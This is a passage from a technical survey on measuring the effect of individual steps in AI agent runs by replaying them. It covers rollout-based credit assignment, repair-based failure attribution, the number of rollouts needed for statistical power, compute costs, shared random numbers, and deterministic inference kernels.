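In a team of agents, the altered unit can be a whole message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies small teams that solve mathematics problems. In the simplest team, one agent writes a plan and another writes the solution. The paper's method, C3, holds everything before a message fixed, samples several alternatives from the agent that wrote it, and runs the rest of the team to completion several times from each. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives. If four plans succeed in 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of continuations, the first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33.

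This method estimates a message's effect relative to drawing another message from the same policy. The other alternatives are independent draws from that policy, so their average outcome estimates the value before the message. That average excludes the message itself so that it isn't compared with itself. The method also runs several fresh continuations from each alternative, so it doesn't need the recorded outcome.

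Chen and colleagues tested the credits by comparing the ranking from four continuations per message with a separate ranking from 16. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two independent rankings from 16 continuations each. A critic trained on C3's rollouts reached only 0.29, and up to four times as much training data did not raise it to the level of the four-continuation ranking. This matches the audits of PPO's critics, although here the critic had to score whole messages.

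Credit was much harder to measure in longer teams. When Chen and colleagues split the four continuations into two halves, the two rankings of the alternative opening messages correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. This was mainly because the choice of opening message affected the answer less in longer chains, and hardly at all in the chain of ten. From the shortest chain to the longest, the variance of the true differences between alternatives fell from 0.077 to 0.003, while the noise variance only about doubled.

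Other methods judge an agent by deleting its message and checking how the team does without it. Chen and colleagues show that this measures the value of having any message from that agent, because the other agents receive an input they would rarely or never see in a normal run. Deletion shifts the credit of all the agent's alternative messages by the same amount, and more rollouts do not remove the shift. The shift does not change how those messages rank against each other, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

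C3 also worked as a training signal. With answers limited to 512 tokens, a two-agent team trained with it scored 82.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the gains over the untrained model across four benchmarks were much smaller, at 2.3 points for C3 and 1.2 for the critic. These teams communicate only through recorded text, so the results don't show that the method would work as well for agents that change files or databases.

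*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) adds another control for tests that break part of a team's organization. Three versions continue from the same prefix: one intact, one with a broken component, and one in which the investigator breaks the component and then restores it. If the restored version does worse than the intact one, the break itself cannot explain the difference, because both versions have the same working component. Randomness in the later model calls can still make their results differ, so this control also needs repeated runs.

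### Failure from a prefix and failure from the start

Some failed runs have no decisive mistake because the agent would probably have failed anyway. *Before the Fall* tries to identify these runs by comparing the chance of failure from a prefix with the chance of failure from the start of the task. If an agent fails 34% of the time from the start but 90% of the time after opening the wrong file, failure became much more likely during the run. If the agent fails 95% of the time from the start, no later step can raise that figure by much, and the task is probably too hard for the agent.

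The study ran agents based on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, files and email, and inventory. It examined 25 natural failures and 50 runs in which the researchers had introduced a subtle fault, such as altered evidence or a changed tool-call argument.

| Diagnosis | Natural failures | Runs with a subtle fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure became much more likely partway through | 13 | 7 |
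| Failure was already likely at the start | 5 | 20 |
| Results were unstable under replay | 7 | 23 |

Even when the researchers had planted the fault themselves, almost half of the runs gave unstable results. They take this as a reason to report uncertainty instead of naming a root cause for every failure. The study had only 25 natural failures, so the share with a clear turning point could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

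It is well suited to separating kinds of failure because it uses repeated runs and a baseline at the start. It is less suited to measuring a single step, because it compares the baseline with the combined effect of every step in the prefix. If five steps each raise the chance of failure by ten percentage points, the failure rate may not look clearly worse than the baseline until the third or fourth step, even though that step did no more damage than the others. Subtracting the failure rates of neighbouring prefixes would give the effect of each step.

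### Repairs and their causes

Liu and Li place *Causal Agent Replay*, *CausalFlow* and *C3* in the same category because all three intervene on a step and assess what follows. Unlike the other two, *CausalFlow* replaces a step with a better one and tests whether the failed run then succeeds. *REFLECT* does something similar, as does *AgenTracer*, which according to Shah substitutes known correct actions. *ToolAnchor* (2026) also replaces individual decisions in failed runs, but to create training material.

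A successful repair shows that a particular action could still make the run pass at that point, but not that the original step caused the failure. In the date bug, the damage occurs at step 4, and the agent writes a harmless summary in step 11. Replacing that summary with a command that corrects the current file would make the run pass. Canale and Soulis tested something close to this by allowing GPT-6.1 Sol to change only the last step of each failed run. Its replacements raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 45 points when it could choose any step.

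### How often a repair succeeds by chance

A lucky re-run becomes more likely with every step that an investigator tests. Suppose the unaltered prefix leads to success 30% of the time, and an investigator tries one useless replacement at each of ten steps. The chance that all ten runs fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so there is a 97% chance of at least one false repair. Other success rates give the following results, assuming that the rate is the same at every step and that the runs are independent:

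| Success rate without any repair | One try at each of ten steps | Three tries at each of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 30% | 66% |
| 6.9% | 51% | 88% |
| 27.7% | 96% | more than 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

Canale and Soulis measured the first and third rates at two different points in the same failed runs. They cite the second from the *SymTrace* project, which re-ran a dataset of failures without guidance. Even a low rate of spontaneous recovery can produce false repairs if an investigator tests enough steps.

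Repeating the continuation helps if the investigator requires more than one success. If continuations succeed 30% of the time without a repair, the chance that five out of five succeed is only 0.24%. When ten steps are tested, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is about 2.4%. An unaltered control is still needed to measure the success rate without a repair.

### What the repair studies support

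CausalFlow labels a step responsible if any of three proposed replacements for it turns a failed run into a successful one. By this standard, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across grade-school mathematics, Python programming, web research and medical browsing. It describes no re-runs with the original step.

For three of these four benchmarks, a language model predicts the outcome of the altered run instead of the agent completing it. An overly optimistic prediction then has the same effect as a lucky run. The model that proposes repairs also receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the team withheld the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 63% to 41% in web research but did not fall in mathematics or programming. The programming results are the most convincing because software runs the repaired code against real tests.

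The paper attributes most failures to one or a few steps, but one of its experiments seems hard to reconcile with this. The team generated five replacements for each step of 100 failed runs on GSM8K. At 615 steps, at least two of the five succeeded. That is about six steps per run, too many for a successful repair to identify the step that caused the failure.

CausalFlow also reports a "precision" of 68–84% for its choice of steps. The formula counts a choice as correct if some replacement turns failure into success, which is the same test that selected the step, so precision should be 100% by definition. The gap may mean that some repairs did not work a second time, but the paper does not explain it. The figure also does not compare the chosen steps with independently known causes. The results therefore support using CausalFlow to produce corrected examples more than using it to identify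 which steps caused the failures.

*AgenTracer* uses replay to label failed runs and adds runs into which the researchers deliberately introduced a fault. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels to find the step responsible for a failure from the log. On Who&When, this model did up to 18% better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and its feedback improved existing agent teams by 5–14%. These results suggest that the labels are informative, though some could still be wrong. *REFLECT* first guesses which step is at fault, tests a correction by replay, and uses a successful repair to revise its guess. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, which supports replay as an aid to diagnosis.

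According to Canale and Soulis, none of these three methods reports a control that replays the original action at the same step. In their own experiment, the control changed the order of some models. Claude Fable 5.1's replacements led to success in 47.7% of continuations, compared with 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. But replaying the original actions led to success 11.6% of the time at the steps Fable chose and 2.6% at the steps Opus chose. After subtracting these control rates, Opus was ahead by 42.9 to 36.1 points. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was any other difference among the 13 models after correction for multiple comparisons.

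## How many rollouts are needed and what they cost

An estimated step effect is the difference between two averages of random scores, so its precision depends on how many rollouts each branch has. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its score of 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of K independent rollouts has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. When the investigator subtracts one average from the other, the variances add up. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of that sum:

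SE = √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / K )

In the earlier tool example, runs succeeded 80% of the time after tool A and 65% of the time after a redraw. The term in square brackets is therefore 0.16 + 0.2275 = 0.3875. With 8 rollouts per branch, the standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the effect of 0.15. With 100 per branch, it is 0.06.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% level, an estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that mark, the true effect d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so d must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for K gives

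K = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

or about 135 rollouts per branch for the effect of 0.15.

| Success rates compared | Effect | SE, 8 per branch | SE, 100 per branch | Rollouts per branch for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 12 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 135 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1,570 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2,300 |

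The top row compares tool A with tool B instead of with a redraw. Detecting the effect against a redraw takes about eleven times as many rollouts, because most redraws pick A again.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 8 rollouts per branch, a test would detect a true effect of 0.15 only about 10% of the time. An estimate must reach at least 0.43 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would be nearly three times the true effect or more.

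### Rare outcomes

The bottom row of the table could describe an agent that deletes a customer's data in 2% of runs after a particular step and 1% otherwise. Doubling the risk of a serious accident is important, but confirming it takes about 2,300 rollouts per branch. At the 1% rate, it takes 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

The formula for the standard error is also misleading when successes or failures are very rare. If each branch has 20 rollouts and none ends in a deletion, the observed rates give a standard error of 0, even though a branch with a true deletion rate of 14% would still produce no deletions in 20 rollouts about 5% of the time. An investigator can instead score a more common precursor, such as whether the agent opens the deletion tool, but this measures the step's effect on the precursor rather than on deletions.

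### Testing 144 sentences at once

The reasoning traces in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences on average. If an investigator tests every sentence in a trace of that length at the 5% level and none has an effect, about seven will still appear significant. If only three sentences matter, most of the significant results will be false positives.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each sentence's estimated effect must then exceed 3.58 standard errors instead of 1.96, and detecting the effect of 0.15 takes about 336 rollouts per branch instead of 135. Requiring a minimum effect, as Du and colleagues did for consequential steps, also guards against false positives, since a step with no effect will rarely reach that minimum.

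Picking the sentence with the largest measured effect has a similar problem. Near a success rate of one half, with 100 rollouts per branch, the largest of 144 measured effects would typically be around 0.2 in either direction even if all the true effects were zero. The investigator can correct for this by running fresh rollouts for the few highest-ranked sentences and estimating their effects from the new rollouts alone, which takes fairly little extra compute.

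### Scores that cannot be negative

Errors in a success-rate difference are positive about as often as negative, so they average out over many steps. *Thought Anchors* instead uses KL divergence, whose errors don't average out because the true score can't be below zero and sampling noise pushes the estimate upwards.

When both branches have the same true distribution of answers, the estimated divergence is approximately half the sum of the squared differences between the observed shares, each divided by the true share. The squares cannot cancel. With K rollouts in each branch, an answer with true share p contributes (1 − p)/K on average, and adding this up over m possible answers gives

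average score with no effect ≈ (m − 1)/K

With five possible answers and 100 rollouts per branch, the average score is 0.04 even when the sentence has no effect. A true shift from 50% to 60% on a yes-or-no question scores only 0.02. The semantic filter in *Thought Anchors* discards about half of the redraws, which raises the no-effect average to 0.06. With only ten redraws left, it would be roughly 0.22. The estimate also becomes infinite if an answer appears among the redraws but never among the rollouts that keep the sentence, unless the investigator smooths the answer shares first.

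In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of floor for another score, the *total variation distance*. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Two sets of 200 rollouts from the same positions differed by about 0.044 on average. An investigator can estimate the floor for any such score by pooling the rollouts from both branches, randomly splitting them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the score. Repeating this many times shows which scores chance alone would produce.

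### The ceiling on agreement

Noise also limits how well any method for crediting steps can appear to do when an investigator tests it against rollouts. Suppose the true effects of the steps have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a method predicts every one of them perfectly. The measured effects contain additional noise, so the correlation between the predictions and the measurements is

0.10 / √( 0.10² + SE² )

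With the standard errors from the tool example, a perfect method would reach a correlation of 0.41 with 8 rollouts per branch and 0.85 with 100. A method that reached 0.35 with 8 rollouts per branch would therefore be close to perfect.

The ceiling can be estimated by repeating the measurement independently and taking the square root of the correlation between the two sets of measured effects. That correlation would be only 0.17 with 8 rollouts per branch and 0.72 with 100. For example, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between two rankings of agents' messages, each based on 16 continuations per message, so even a perfect ranking would have correlated with either of them at only about 0.85.

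*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) compared several signals used to train agents with the results of replaying steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The signals were judges' scores, probability ratios that take the outcome into account, and the agent's own confidence. None did better than chance at identifying the steps that mattered. This negative result is strong evidence against the signals only if two independent sets of replays would largely agree on which steps mattered. Otherwise, even a good signal could appear to do no better than chance.

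For questions about a *kind* of step, such as whether plans matter more than calculations, testing many steps with few rollouts each is usually better. Consider an investigator who can run 800 pairs of rollouts, with one rollout from each branch, and wants the average effect for one kind of step. With the same figures as before, 8 steps with 100 pairs each give a standard error of 0.042, 100 steps with 8 pairs each give 0.024, and 800 steps with one pair each give 0.022. The résumé experiment by Du and colleagues had this last design.

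### The cost of testing every step

A rollout from the beginning of a run costs as much as a full run, and a rollout from near the end costs almost nothing. If the steps are about equally long and the continuations are about as long as the original, the average rollout costs half a run. Therefore

cost of K rollouts from each of T steps ≈ K × T/2 full runs

Zhang's survey cites software-engineering agents that use about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. Analysing one such run with 16 rollouts per turn takes about 67 million tokens, the equivalent of about 512 full runs. Using 135 rollouts per turn would take the equivalent of 4,320 runs. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 rollouts from each sentence take about 30 million tokens.

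The compute needed rises with the square of the run's length, because a run with twice as many steps has twice as many starting points and its rollouts are twice as long on average. Rollouts from earlier steps are longer, so those from the first quarter of the steps make up 44% of the total, and those from the last quarter make up 6%.

For an agent that uses tools, every rollout needs a working copy of the environment as well as tokens. The survey describes AgentPRM, which avoids most of this overhead by training a model to predict values from ordinary runs. It reportedly needs only an eighth as many samples as training on rollout labels. The saving depends on how accurate the predictions are, and the audits of PPO's critic networks give some reason for caution.

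### Reusing rollouts and text

When the alternative to a step is redrawn from the agent, each set of rollouts can serve two neighbouring steps, so testing all T steps takes T + 1 sets instead of 2T. A chosen replacement still needs its own rollouts.

Sharing the rollouts also correlates the errors of neighbouring effects, with a coefficient of −0.5 if all the sets of rollouts are equally noisy. This may explain the opposite advantages in VinePPO's fractions exercise.

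*Prefix caching* also lowers the cost, by avoiding repeated processing of the same text. Before a model can continue a text, it has to process everything written so far, and inference software can store the results for later rollouts. In the *Thought Anchors* example, the rollouts would otherwise reread about 30 million prefix tokens in addition to generating 30 million new ones. Caching can remove nearly all the rereading if the prefixes match exactly and the stored results stay in memory. It doesn't reduce the number of new tokens, which usually cost more to generate than prefix tokens cost to read.

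### Searching for the first error

Finding where a solution first goes wrong may not require rollouts from every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which uses a binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If at least one reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the section it searches until one step remains. A solution with 16 steps requires rollouts from 4 positions instead of 16, and one with 144 steps requires them from about 8.

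OmegaPRM also keeps all the rollouts and can start new searches from them. It gives priority to rollouts that ended in a wrong answer even though most others from the same starting point succeeded, since these probably contain an avoidable mistake. With the same computation, it produced 15 million labelled examples, whereas running rollouts from every step produced 200,000. With 16 steps, the search itself would account for only a factor of about four in this 75-fold gain. Most of the rest presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Many of the resulting examples share the same opening steps, so they probably contain less information than 15 million independent ones would.

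Luo and colleagues trained a process reward model on 1.5 million of these examples and used it to weight the votes of 64 solutions by Google's Gemini Pro. This raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% for a single solution to 69.4%. An unweighted vote reached 67.2%, so most of the improvement came from voting. The weighted vote also reached 67.2% when the reward model was trained on labels from the team's own version of Math-Shepherd.

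The binary search assumes that rollouts correctly show whether the steps so far contain a mistake, but it uses the same rule as Math-Shepherd's hard labels and so is subject to the same errors. If the model recovers from a mistake in even one of the eight rollouts, the search permanently skips that mistake. If all eight fail only because the problem is hard, the search looks too early in the solution. A search over 16 steps makes four of these decisions in a row, and a single wrong one leads it to the wrong step. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding questions that were very easy or very hard for the model.

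The method has particular trouble with runs whose chance of success falls and then rises again. The *Thought Anchors* trace about binary digits followed this pattern, although OmegaPRM would not have searched it because it ended correctly. But if a trace recovered in the same way and then failed because of a later mistake, rollouts from the midpoint would often succeed. The search would then treat the first half as sound and miss the early error. Agents that test their work and fix their mistakes probably produce many such runs.

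### Spending more on uncertain steps

The variance p(1 − p) is largest when a step leads to success about half the time, so using the same number of rollouts for every step wastes them where the outcome is nearly certain. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with 6 rollouts and add more until the estimate is precise enough, up to 32. Steps with a value between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about 7. Earlier methods used 16 for every step.

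This makes the precision roughly equal across steps. The standard error of the value is about 0.11 both for a step with a value of 0.5 and 20 rollouts and for one with a value of 0.1 and 7 rollouts. The number of rollouts saved depends on how many steps have nearly certain outcomes. If 80% of them do and the rest are near one half, the average is 9.6 rollouts per step, 40% fewer than with the fixed number.

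The weak point is the decision to stop early. A step that leads to success 20% of the time has a 26% chance of failing in all of its first six rollouts, and if the procedure stops there, it records the step's value as 0. Ma and colleagues also sort the rollouts into three clusters by length and confidence, but the clusters affect only when sampling stops. The final estimate weights each cluster's success rate by its number of rollouts, which gives the overall success rate.

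Their reward model guided searches for mathematical solutions better than several earlier reward models. It was trained on different data from all of them and used a different base model from some, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from adaptive sampling.

### Smoothing between abrupt changes

The token-by-token study of GPT-3.5 found long stretches in which the distribution of outcomes stays nearly constant. *Forking Fast* combines rollouts from neighbouring positions within such a stretch, which reduces the noise because they measure almost the same thing.

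Bigelow and colleagues collected 1.77 billion tokens of rollouts on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. They ran 200 continuations for each plausible next token at every position they resampled, which was every token for one model and every sentence for the other, a reasoning model. The noise in their estimates fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts, as it should if the rollouts are independent. With enough rollouts, most of the jagged changes between positions disappeared, leaving a few sharp jumps.

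Their method first locates these jumps, or *change points*, with a statistical procedure. It then smooths the answer counts within each stretch between jumps by averaging them, giving more weight to nearby positions. The table shows how many times more rollouts the unsmoothed data would need to be equally accurate.

| Rollouts per position | Every fourth token | Every token | Every sentence (reasoning model) |
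|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

These are averages over all positions, most of which are in flat stretches. Smoothing helped less near the jumps, which are usually what an investigator is looking for. It improved estimates around changes of at least 0.10 in total variation distance, but no longer helped at 0.15, and around changes of at least 0.20 the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Skipping positions is also risky near jumps. With 30 rollouts per position, the error there rose from 0.07 when sampling every fourth token to 0.16 when sampling every sixteenth, where the method effectively missed the jumps.

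The 90% intervals around the smoothed estimates contained the true value only 48–64% of the time, and Bigelow and colleagues recommend not using these intervals. The method also makes estimates at neighbouring positions similar between two change points, so a small difference there isn't evidence that a step had no effect.

It would be sensible to smooth the results of a low-compute first pass, find the likely jumps, and then run fresh rollouts on both sides of each. It is less clear that smoothing would help with tool-using agents, because a run of 12 or 64 turns has far fewer neighbours to combine than a text of several hundred tokens, and a single command can change the situation completely.

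### Choosing which steps to replay

An investigator can also replay only the promising steps. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a training method for agents, ranks steps by the *entropy* of the next action and branches at the highest-ranked ones. Entropy measures how undecided the agent is, from 0 when one action is certain to a maximum when all are equally likely. The reasoning is that branching where the agent is confident mostly produces near-duplicate rollouts.

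This works well for finding decisions that could have gone either way, but it can miss a rare mistake. Suppose the policy makes the right choice 98% of the time and a fatal one 2%. The entropy is only 0.10, compared with 0.61 for a 70–30 choice, so the step would rank low. But if the recorded run contains the fatal choice, that choice's effect compared with a redraw could be close to −1. For diagnosing a single run, the probability of the action the agent actually took may be a better guide than the entropy. Neither measure helps find a mistake that the agent makes almost every time, since redraws would nearly always repeat it.

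*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) compares methods for training software-engineering agents with equal compute, 48 hours on an H100 graphics processor per training repetition. Its method uses a selector to pick which steps to replay and runs four replays for each training run. Agents trained this way solved 36.2% of 500 test tasks, compared with 33.3% for ordinary GRPO without replays. Another version, which used the same number of replays only to pick better runs to train on, reached 34.4%. Crediting individual actions therefore seems to account for part of the gain. The exact size of the difference between 36.2% and 34.4% is uncertain because each method had only three training repetitions, with a standard deviation of almost one percentage point.

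### Sharing random numbers between branches

The methods described so far reduce the number of rollouts or their length. The alternative is to make the noise in the two branches similar, so that much of it cancels when the investigator subtracts one branch's result from the other's. Simulation researchers have long used this technique, called *common random numbers*, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites work on it from 1992.

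In the tool example, suppose each rollout depended on one random number between 0 and 1, with success after A if the number is below 0.80 and success after a redraw if it is below 0.65. If both branches use the same number, their outcomes differ only when it falls between 0.65 and 0.80. The variance of the difference then drops from 0.3875 to 0.1275, the lowest possible for these two success rates, and about 45 pairs are enough instead of 135.

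*Cord* (2026) gives a formula for the reduction when both alternatives come from the same distribution. Let m(u) be the average outcome for a given set of random numbers u. Sharing u lowers the variance of the difference by

2 × Var[ m(u) ]

so the gain depends entirely on how much the random numbers by themselves predict the outcome. It is zero if every set of random numbers leads to success equally often. For two different fixed steps, the reduction is instead twice the covariance between their outcomes, which can even be negative.

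### Coupling the choice of tokens

With language models, it matters how the software turns a random number into a token. Commonly, it lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains the random number. If the probability of an early token changes, the later intervals shift, and the same number may select a different token even if the original one is as probable as before.

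*Gumbel-max sampling* avoids most of this by giving each token its own random number. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, write it as

next token = the token v with the largest value of log P(v) + U(v)

where P(v) is the probability of token v and U(v) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. This distribution has the convenient property that each token wins with exactly its own probability. If another branch uses the same U values, a token that wins in one branch will often win in the other as well, even if the probabilities have changed somewhat.

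Suppose the next action is "search", "open" or "edit", with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in one branch and 30%, 30% and 40% in the other. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.20.

| Method of sampling | Chance that both branches pick the same action |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 32% |
| Shared number, intervals end to end | 60% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 75% |
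| Best possible | 80% |

No method can make the branches agree with a probability above 1 − TV, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) shows that using shared random numbers with intervals generally falls short of this limit. For Gumbel sampling, *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) proves that the branches differ with a probability of at most 2TV/(1 + TV), so they agree at least 67% of the time in this example. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) shows that no method can improve on this guarantee in the worst case if each branch has to choose its token without knowing the other's probabilities, as happens when one branch is a stored run.

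### Why the gain fades

The two branches of a step-effect experiment begin with different text, so their next-token probabilities differ from the start. If the total variation distance between them is only 0.02 at each token, even the best coupling keeps the continuations identical for 100 tokens just 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). After the branches diverge, the hundredth token may be part of a search query in one and an apology in the other, so the same random number no longer affects the same decision. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), which uses shared random numbers to compare whole models, likewise finds that sharing them helps most when the models' next-token probabilities are close.

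*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* derives each random number from the run, the step and the repetition, not from the preceding text. Both branches therefore use the same numbers at the start of turn 10, even if turn 9 was longer in one of them. This may restore some of the benefit of sharing random numbers when both branches reach a similar decision, but it doesn't remove differences between their situations.

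The gain does last when a redraw repeats the recorded step, which happens 70% of the time in the tool example. If the call and its output are the same, the two branches are in the same situation, so the expected difference between them is zero and the investigator doesn't need to run them. Even if sharing random numbers has no benefit in the other 30% of pairs, setting the repeated pairs to zero reduces the variance from 0.3875 to 0.1635, so about 57 redraws are enough. Only about 17 of these pick tool B and require a pair of complete rollouts, for a total of roughly 34 rollouts instead of 270. This saving depends on exact repeats, which are common for short tool calls and rare for sentences of free text.

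Agents also get randomness from their environment, such as simulated users or network delays. Farzaneh and colleagues note that software can record the model's random numbers as it samples, but a real environment's are hidden and have to be inferred. For an agent that configures a simulated 5G base station, they used the model's recorded noise and an estimate of the environment's to predict what would have happened after a different request. Their mean error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the system with the new request. This agent chooses one configuration per run, so its branches have little time to diverge. The reference outcome also used the original random seed, which favours a method that tries to reconstruct it.

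An investigator who shares random numbers across branches has to calculate the standard error from the differences within pairs, because the formula for independent branches ignores the noise that cancels and gives an interval that is too wide. At a temperature of zero, there is no sampling noise to share, although repeated runs can still differ because of small numerical variations in how the model computes its probabilities.

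## Restoring the model's state from text

Those small numerical variations affect resampling because every rollout starts by restoring the model to an earlier point. Researchers usually do this by feeding the model the text up to that point again, which Kazemnejad and colleagues treated as a complete reset. The reset is nearly complete, but the model and its software also held information at that point that isn't in the text.

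### What the model holds besides the text

A language model reads the whole prompt in parallel during *prefill*, then generates one token at a time during *decode*. In both phases, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when attending to that token from later ones. Inference software stores these in the *key-value cache*, which prefix caching reuses for later rollouts. In exact arithmetic, re-feeding the same tokens would produce an identical cache.

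The software also holds the state of its random number generator, which the text doesn't determine. An investigator doesn't need to restore this state to sample fresh rollouts, only to repeat a particular run or share random numbers between branches. SGLang, a widely used inference program, can compute the random numbers from a seed attached to each request, so the same inputs and seed always give the same token, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

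### Text that returns as different tokens

Tokenizing saved text doesn't always reproduce the tokens the model generated. A model may write "hello" as the two tokens "he" and "llo", while the tokenizer encodes the same word as one token. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes this problem in training loops that convert an agent's output to text and back to tokens. Software that parses a tool call and writes it out again can also change its spacing or the order of its arguments.

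The *chat template*, which converts a list of messages into a single string, can change earlier turns too. Qwen3's template puts an empty thinking block before a tool call, but drops the block once the tool's result follows. Of nineteen templates Hugging Face tested, only Qwen3's changed earlier text when a tool result arrived.

These changes give the model a different prefix, so their effects may not average out over many rollouts. Saving the token IDs and feeding those back in avoids the problem. vLLM is another common inference program, and its *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns the exact IDs. An investigator also has to save what the model read at each step. Some coding agents replace old turns with a summary when the context fills up, so the full log is not the prefix of any later step.

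### Why identical tokens give different probabilities

Even with identical tokens, the rebuilt cache usually differs slightly from the original, because computers round after each addition and the result therefore depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

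A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and a graphics processor divides these sums among its many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a model's forward pass normally adds numbers in a fixed order for a given batch, which is the group of requests that the software processes together. It concludes that the common explanation for varying outputs, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. However, the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. With few requests, the software may split each sum into more pieces to keep all the cores busy. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in one's own.

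The division between prefill and decode has a similar effect. Suppose an attention program adds in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. It uses three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones. If it reads all 128 tokens at once, it uses four. Re-feeding can therefore change the result even when no other requests are running.

These differences are tiny, but they can change a token when two candidates are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

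Running one request at a time removes the influence of other requests, and Shah reports that a local model then replays exactly if the seed is fixed. But Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that the default attention software on an H100 processor gave different outputs for the same single request, and that disabling that software removed the differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, also found significant differences in responses after changes to the batch size, the number of processors or the processor version.

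### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, such as a matrix multiplication. A *batch-invariant* kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For attention, it splits the tokens into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to occupy four cores, and into fewer pieces when the cores are busy. Thinking Machines Lab's version always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

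Deterministic generation is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured much larger slowdowns for bigger models running on four processors, where the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes in advance the settings that the software would otherwise choose according to the batch.

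An investigator running thousands of rollouts cares more about total throughput than about the delay for each request. Xin and colleagues measured total throughput for seeded rollouts at temperature 1. The figures below for SGLang's deterministic mode are calculated from the two ratios they reported.

| Throughput relative to standard settings | Detent | SGLang's deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
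| Llama-3.1-8B, one processor | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, four processors | 84% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, four processors | 87% | 65% |

The same number of rollouts would thus take about 25–55% more computing time with SGLang's mode and, by its developers' figures, 9–20% more with Detent. Detent's developers also report that all 512 test rollouts for each model replayed exactly in different batches. SGLang's seeded rollouts changed when even one other request in the batch used greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), so an investigator should not mix seeded and greedy requests in a batch.

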